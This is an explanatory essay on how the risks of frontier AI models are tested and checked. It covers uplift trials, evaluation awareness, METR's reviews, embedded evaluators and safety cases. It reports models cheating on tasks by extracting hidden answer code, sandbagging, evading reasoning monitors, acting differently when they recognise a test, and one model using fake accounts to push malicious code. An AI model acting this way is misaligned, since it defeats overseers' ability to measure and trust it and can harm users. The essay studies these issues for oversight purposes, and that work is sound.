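| Anthropic, planning | Small groups with up to two days each | Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, against the internet alone | Average plan score of 63%, against 25% | 13 points either side of each score |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices over eight weeks | Leading models plus the internet, against the internet alone | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
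| *LLM Novice Uplift*, computer tasks | Novices | AI models, against the internet alone | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% | Odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |

In Anthropic's trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it. The company had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out the need for stronger protections. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and the trial could not have registered a fivefold uplift. The scores also don't measure a plan's chance of working, since one wrong step can make a mostly correct plan fail.

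Hong and colleagues measured how well people could do hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use search engines, videos and other online sources without AI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They worked without instruction on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group.

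The computer trial supports the opposite conclusion. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which somewhat overstates the gain, but accuracy was still about three and a half times as high with AI. On one set of virology questions, the AI group did no better, scoring 0.53 against the other group's 0.58. Both groups had the main scientific paper on the subject, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which the model would otherwise have made easier.

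### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The laboratory result has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The result therefore does not prove that AI gave no help.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed over 400 people in each group for a 90% chance.

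The AI group did better on finer measures. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

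The trial did make very large effects unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. That is useful because a tenfold uplift would have been a clear warning. The researchers also checked whether the control group had secretly used AI, which would have hidden a difference, as contamination did between Kehoe's groups. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

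The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although people judge the health of cells by how they look. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

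### Results about last year's models

The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before that date and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, after Anthropic had judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the company's thresholds.

A late result can still show danger. If novices do much better with an old model, they will probably do at least as well with a stronger one. A reassuring result applies less well to newer models, because they may supply the help that the older one couldn't. In the laboratory trial, for example, AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since then make fewer errors of this kind. A developer that has to show its latest model is safe would need to argue that such improvements don't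 matter, or run the trial again and get another late result.

Some later trials seem to have been less reassuring. In October 2026, Amodei told a critic that "concerning results in bio uplift trials" were one reason for Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. It told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

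Test awareness can distort the results of both behaviour and ability tests. In a behaviour test, a model that would otherwise sabotage its user's work might not do so because it suspects someone is watching. In an ability test, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Both possibilities make a reassuring result weaker evidence, because a dangerous model could produce it too.

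How much a passed test shows depends on how often an untrustworthy model would pass it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that a model is untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy model passes a behaviour test 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is untrustworthy from 10% to about 1%. If an untrustworthy model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass provides almost no evidence and lowers the chance only to about 9%.

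OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report on its latest models, on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitoring is one of the main ways to check why a model behaved well. Together, the two findings make a good test result harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI had already cautioned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

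The same problem affects judgements about ability. Mowshowitz notes that the new models scored slightly lower on one group of biology tests and worries about sandbagging. The small drop could just as well be due to chance or a change in how the models handle risky questions. This doubt doesn't need to be resolved when tests show that a model has the capability. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and test awareness gives no reason to think they are less capable than they appeared.

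Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scores each test transcript. The scoring model found that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did little to estimate whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

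That missing estimate matters more than the 43%. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of all its transcripts, and awareness of being tested suppressed all misbehaviour in the 43% where it played a part. The misbehaviour would then have come entirely from the other 57%, so the true rate would be 2 ÷ 0.57, or 3.5%, less than double the measured rate. The correction could be much larger if the most tempting tests are also the easiest to recognise, or if the tools miss some of the awareness.

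A more direct method is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task that tempted models to cheat, and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model from November, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a few days, covered a single task, and used the line that had made the most telling difference in earlier tests. But it suggests that for a model like Fable 5.2, an obvious test could make cheating look several times rarer than it is.

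Researchers can also disagree about why a model has improved. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real programmer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test. Either explanation would account for good test results, so more good results of the same kind would not show which is right.

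A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily behave badly in private. It could behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to do. But testers mostly see how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, so they have difficulty confirming this.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic faced all these problems in its August 2026 risk report. It argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

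The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic could have written much the same report about more dangerous models, the report is weak evidence that these models were safe. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

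Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were better able to judge its argument than to check the facts behind it.

Anthropic concluded that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it had trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It judged that some of these lines of evidence, taken alone, made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. If four checks each had a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model and failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, the chance would stay at 30%. At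 least some of these checks could fail together if models recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic listed as a limitation of its report that this awareness might be more common than it believed.

METR had already raised this problem in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It agreed because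 of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field.

METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but found its evidence too weak. Given METR's October findings, the models could stay in use under a permissive default, but the same findings would count against them under a restrictive one.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker with each new model. METR's tasks were already too easy to set an upper limit on the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models covered by the August report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. If so, an evaluator with full access to a company's evidence could still be unable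 to reach a confident answer.

### Passing a test without being dangerous

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. By 2025 the leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory biology, yet in the laboratory trial, novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who did not. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up. A high score may therefore show that a model could help an expert without showing that it meets a threshold for helping novices.

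In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not rule the danger out. The trial began a month later, and its participants could use the model without its safety classifiers. The model still did not measurably help them finish, which is some evidence that the precaution was stricter than the model required. But the trial did not rule the danger out either. It could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, and Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic technical training, who might make better use of the model than complete novices.

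Such precautions have drawbacks. Filters that block questions about dangerous viruses are likely to block some from people developing vaccines. If developers restrict every model that does well in an exam, they will hinder this kind of work whether or not a high score means the model is dangerous in practice. After a few false alarms, people may also take later warnings less seriously.

A model can pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had for any public model tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with programming skills it had not shown, while counting them as failures could hide skills it would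 have shown if it had done the work. Counting them as failures would also overlook the model's ability to get around the test's restrictions, which is itself worrying.

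## Who produces the evidence, and who can check it?

METR could judge Anthropic's safety argument only from material that Anthropic chose to show it. Most evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them, much as most evidence about lead once came from the Kettering Laboratory. Research on medicine shows that financial interests are often associated with results that favor those interests.

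### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best evidence on how results differ by funder is a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

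Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its treatment with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

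The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because nobody assigns sponsors at random and companies may pay for trials of the most promising drugs. It also provides little evidence on harm, because only four papers compared findings about side effects. Their combined ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might be anywhere from about a third less likely than others to report reassuring findings on harm to almost three times as likely.

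### Industry ties in AI research

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that technology companies have a similar hold on AI research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One study they cite found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Another found that 100 influential machine-learning papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics.

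These figures show ties and priorities but don't measure their effect on findings. Nobody has compared sponsored and independent studies of AI the way Lundh and colleagues did for drugs. Doing so for dangerous-capability evaluations would be hard, because it would require many pairs of sponsored and independent tests of similar models, and a developer decides who may test a model before its release.

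The direction of any bias is also harder to predict than in drug trials. Drug and AI companies both want their products to look effective and safe, but a test of hacking ability measures both a model's usefulness and its danger, so an AI company might gain from a high score. Tests of whether a model deceives its users are more like drug safety trials, since the developer has an obvious interest in finding no deception.

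Unpublished results are a problem in both fields. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had little to gain by writing it.

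Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching rules. Five of its 17 authors had company positions that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name the companies.

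A legislator reading the article would have seen only university affiliations, though the company ties were hardly secret, since founders are usually easy to look up. The omission doesn't refute the article's argument. The version published in the journal Science in July 2025 does list its authors' interests, including positions at World Labs and Databricks. It also recommends that outside testers disclose whether developers pay them and whether they are free to report unfavourable results.

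### Who tests frontier models

Developers run most tests themselves. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models, largely by agreement with the companies. Outside organisations, most of them small, run the rest. OpenAI says such assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", a company's tendency to find what it expects.

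Until recently, outsiders usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model might do damage while the company is using it internally, months before the public gets it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and outsiders can't check those by testing the finished model. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, uses the Hugging Face incident as its example because the behaviour arose well before the final version. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself.

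In an early attempt at broader access, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies kept nothing important to its conclusions out of the published version, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

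In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

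| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six people | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
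| Delay | METR published an assessment a week after finishing work at the company | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce cannot report results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangement is the narrower one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including material the public cannot see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

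NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will have more independence because it can set its own priorities while looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful results).

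Apollo's terms with OpenAI include an unusual limit on publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The condition keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories. OpenAI cannot, however, demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

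Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to examiners who work inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, subject to Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

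Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The removed evidence mattered because this estimate was close to the doubling that defines Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

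That is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants to slow the race. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the estimate. They have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

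These terms are still better than those for METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published on 20 October under an older agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, much as Ethyl could with the Bureau of Mines. Anthropic did not use this power. The reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

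### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this description. The trust can also request a review at any other time, but that review may be private.

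A report that hides nothing important has less need of a reviewer, because anyone can check it. Requiring review only for models above a capability threshold is harder to defend, because a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold could hide evidence that the model belongs above it. One safeguard is that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading.

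Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need expertise in how AI tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also advises against reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct. They must also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

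These terms are strong once a review is compulsory. So far, Anthropic has mostly invited reviews that the policy did not require, so it could stop inviting them.

### Companies that publish bad news

Developers publish many unwelcome results, which anyone who suspects them of burying such results has to explain. Anthropic disclosed that its own elicitation had been poor and that a trial of Claude Opus 4 had produced worrying results, and OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was skilled at evading monitors. Ethyl published nothing comparable about its own product in the 1920s.

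Outside criticism has also led to corrections. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. An appendix explains the two versions of the review, which readers can compare.

This record makes wholesale concealment less likely, but it can't show how much the companies leave out, because they choose which tests to run and which results to describe in detail. A warning about a powerful model can also advertise it, so the most convincing disclosures are those that bring no commercial advantage, such as an admission that the company's own tests were poor.

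### Money, access and legal protection

Independent funding would remove an evaluator's fear of losing a paying client. It could also pay for studies that developers have little reason to commission, such as larger laboratory trials. METR already accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the companies give it large amounts of free model use, and it cannot examine unreleased models without their permission. Anthropic could redact METR's best evidence despite never having paid METR. Public money would not remove this dependence on developers either, and it can run out, as the Public Health Service's failure to continue its 1926 study shows.

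A legal right of access would prevent a company from shutting out a critical evaluator or withholding an embarrassing record. To be of much use, the right would have to cover internal models and let someone other than the company choose the evaluators. It would not by itself let evaluators publish their findings. Companies have good reasons to keep some details from thieves and competitors, so a law could require that the unredacted evidence go to a public agency instead of being published, as Transluce will send its findings to OpenAI's board committee. Inconclusive tests would remain inconclusive even with access, and each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods adds to the risk of a leak.

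Legal protection would help researchers who test models without a company's invitation. To find out whether someone could misuse a released model, they often have to get around its safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", which would protect people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Security researchers in the United States have similar protections.

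A legal safe harbour would let critics repeat a developer's tests on a released model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Similar protection might have helped Randolph Byers, whom the lead industry threatened with a lawsuit in 1943. Some malicious users would claim to be researchers, so protection would need to depend on a person's conduct. But a safe harbour would not give outside researchers access to a company's training records or unreleased models, so they would still learn about a dangerous model only after its release.

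## Could developers show that a model is safe?

Better access makes it easier for outsiders to look for danger, but the burden of finding it still falls on them. In 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, objected to the assumption that a model is safe if independent testers find no problems. He wanted developers to produce evidence of safety and a government body to review it, as happens with new drugs in the United States.

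### Proposals to reverse the burden

*Taking control*, published in October 2023, proposed prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gave "affirmative evidence of safety". It also conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed that regulators would choose which risks matter and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. Their illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Such limits also need to specify a period, because 1 in 100,000 per model is much laxer than 1 in 100,000 per year if companies release dozens of models a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)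 also puts the burden of proof on developers, and adds that governments must build the capacity to check what developers claim.

The best-known version is a statement that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

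The statement sets a restrictive default, but it does not specify who would declare a consensus or what evidence should produce one. Its second condition is public consent, which the public could withhold even if everyone agreed that a system was safe.

### The four parts of a safety case

Engineers already have a format for this kind of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

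- the objective, which defines "safe enough", often as a limit on risk;
- the argument, which explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective;
- the evidence, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer built the system;
- the scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds.

Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so a gap in the safety case counts against the developer. Besides showing that it followed its own safety framework, the developer has to explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

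### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

The simplest safety case claims that a model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to use it that way. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model open to anyone with a free account. Their objective is a chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Here is how such a case might look for a biological attack:

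| Part | What the developer says | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The chance that the model causes such an attack is below 1 in 10 million a year | The limit ignores smaller attacks, and many models could each use up the same allowance |
| Argument | An attacker would need help with certain steps, and the model cannot give it | There is another route, or the attacker gets the missing help elsewhere |
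| Evidence | Novices with the model do no better in a laboratory, and experts cannot draw out the missing skills | The trial is too small, or the experts elicit the skills badly |
| Scope | The case holds for a year, allowing for better prompts and software and a little further training | A thief takes the weights, or the model improves faster than expected |

No test could measure a risk of 1 in 10 million directly. The developer would have to multiply several estimates. Suppose it puts the chance that its tests missed the ability at 1%, the chance that a serious attacker then tries within the year at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the attack succeeds at 1%. The product is

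0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or exactly 1 in 10 million. If the chance that the tests missed the ability is really 20%, the risk is 20 times the limit. The case is therefore only as good as its weakest estimate, and a reviewer can at least see which estimate that is.

Google DeepMind published a real case of this type in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither.

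*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six outside reviewers, who praised its clarity but criticized its premise about stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out one faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. Both incidents show that one approved change can cause major damage, but because they were accidents, they don't show how easily a scheming model could get a harmful change approved.

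The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The case covered "internal deployment", a vague scope that could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. They applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was only research.

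### When the model becomes capable

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability only until it gains that ability. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks by GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, because the model has reached the company's "Critical" threshold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that models' abilities in AI research are also getting harder to measure, so a developer may lose the evidence that a model lacks an ability before the model gains it. Developers are also working to give models abilities that would make the argument false. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case point out that a model is a better product if it is aware of its situation.

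*Safety Cases* (2024) describes three arguments besides inability. In a control argument, the developer shows that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model or a user attempted it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model would not cause the harm even though it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have judged the model safe.

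Control is the most familiar of these because people can attack safeguards and see whether they hold. But the safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Even if no contractor misused a model, a safety case that assumed the classifiers covered all traffic would have been wrong during that time.

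Trustworthiness is harder to show, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking the tools that developers use to read a model's internal activity. Someone would prepare, say, 100 models that behave identically in the cases examined, but train some of them to disobey when nobody is watching. The developer wouldn't be told how many, and would have to identify them from their internal activity alone. A good score would show that the tools can find deception that researchers planted, though deception that arose by accident in training might look different.

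A deference argument only moves the problem, because the developer must first show that the judging systems are trustworthy.

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of the three kinds of argument. Developers have since begun to combine them. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which is an inability argument. The third concerns trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth say that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. But METR's reviewers were persuaded mainly by the models' limited abilities, and that argument will stop working as models become more capable.

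### What the burden costs in other industries

Several industries already make the manufacturer show safety before it can sell or operate something. They ask for very different things.

| Field | What the maker must show | Standard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drugs, since 1962 | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Well-controlled trials, and all reasonably applicable safety tests | Years of trials, and some useful drugs arrive late or never |
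| EU chemicals, since 2007 | The company has data on the chemical's hazards and can control the risks | More data for larger quantities; a stricter test for the most worrying substances | Testing, paperwork and some withdrawn products |
| British nuclear power | The plant's risks are within set limits and as low as reasonably practicable | A safety case that the regulator accepts | Long design reviews and expensive changes |

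Drug trials in people commonly take six years or more. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 after it. The law may not explain the whole fall, since other countries also saw a decline, but patients did miss out on some new drugs. Requiring drug makers to prove safety also doesn't guarantee that a drug is safe. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after finding that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

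REACH, the European chemicals law, has the slogan "no data, no market". A company that sells a hazardous chemical in quantity must estimate people's exposure and show that it is below the highest level the company considers harmless. The most worrying substances need specific authorisation. If such a substance has no known safe level, this comparison is impossible, and the applicant must show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. Tetraethyl lead has been on the authorisation list since 2022, so companies must apply for authorisation to blend it into aviation fuel in the EU.

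In 2003 the European Commission expected the law to cost the chemicals industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years and to remove 1% or 2% of substances from the market. Companies had until 2018 to register many of the chemicals they already sold, and kept selling them in the meantime. German government scientists later found that about a third of the files they checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. A reversed burden of proof is much weaker if nobody checks the evidence before sales begin.

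British nuclear regulators took from 2007 to 2012 to assess the reactor design for Hinkley Point C. In 2025 a government taskforce led by John Fingleton said overcomplicated regulation had helped make Britain the most expensive country to build nuclear power in.

A five-year review would outlast the commercial life of any current AI model. But much of the delay in these industries comes from physical trials and construction, and an AI developer could start its safety case before training and reuse parts of it for the next model. The more serious difference is that nuclear engineers know how pumps and valves fail and how often, whereas AI developers can't explain in detail why their models do what they do.

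### Can anyone prove a negative?

J. F. Cole, who defended leaded gasoline in 1975, was right that nobody can be certain a substance is harmless, but none of the three industries has to prove that its products are harmless. Regulators decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and the maker has to show that its product's risk is below that level.

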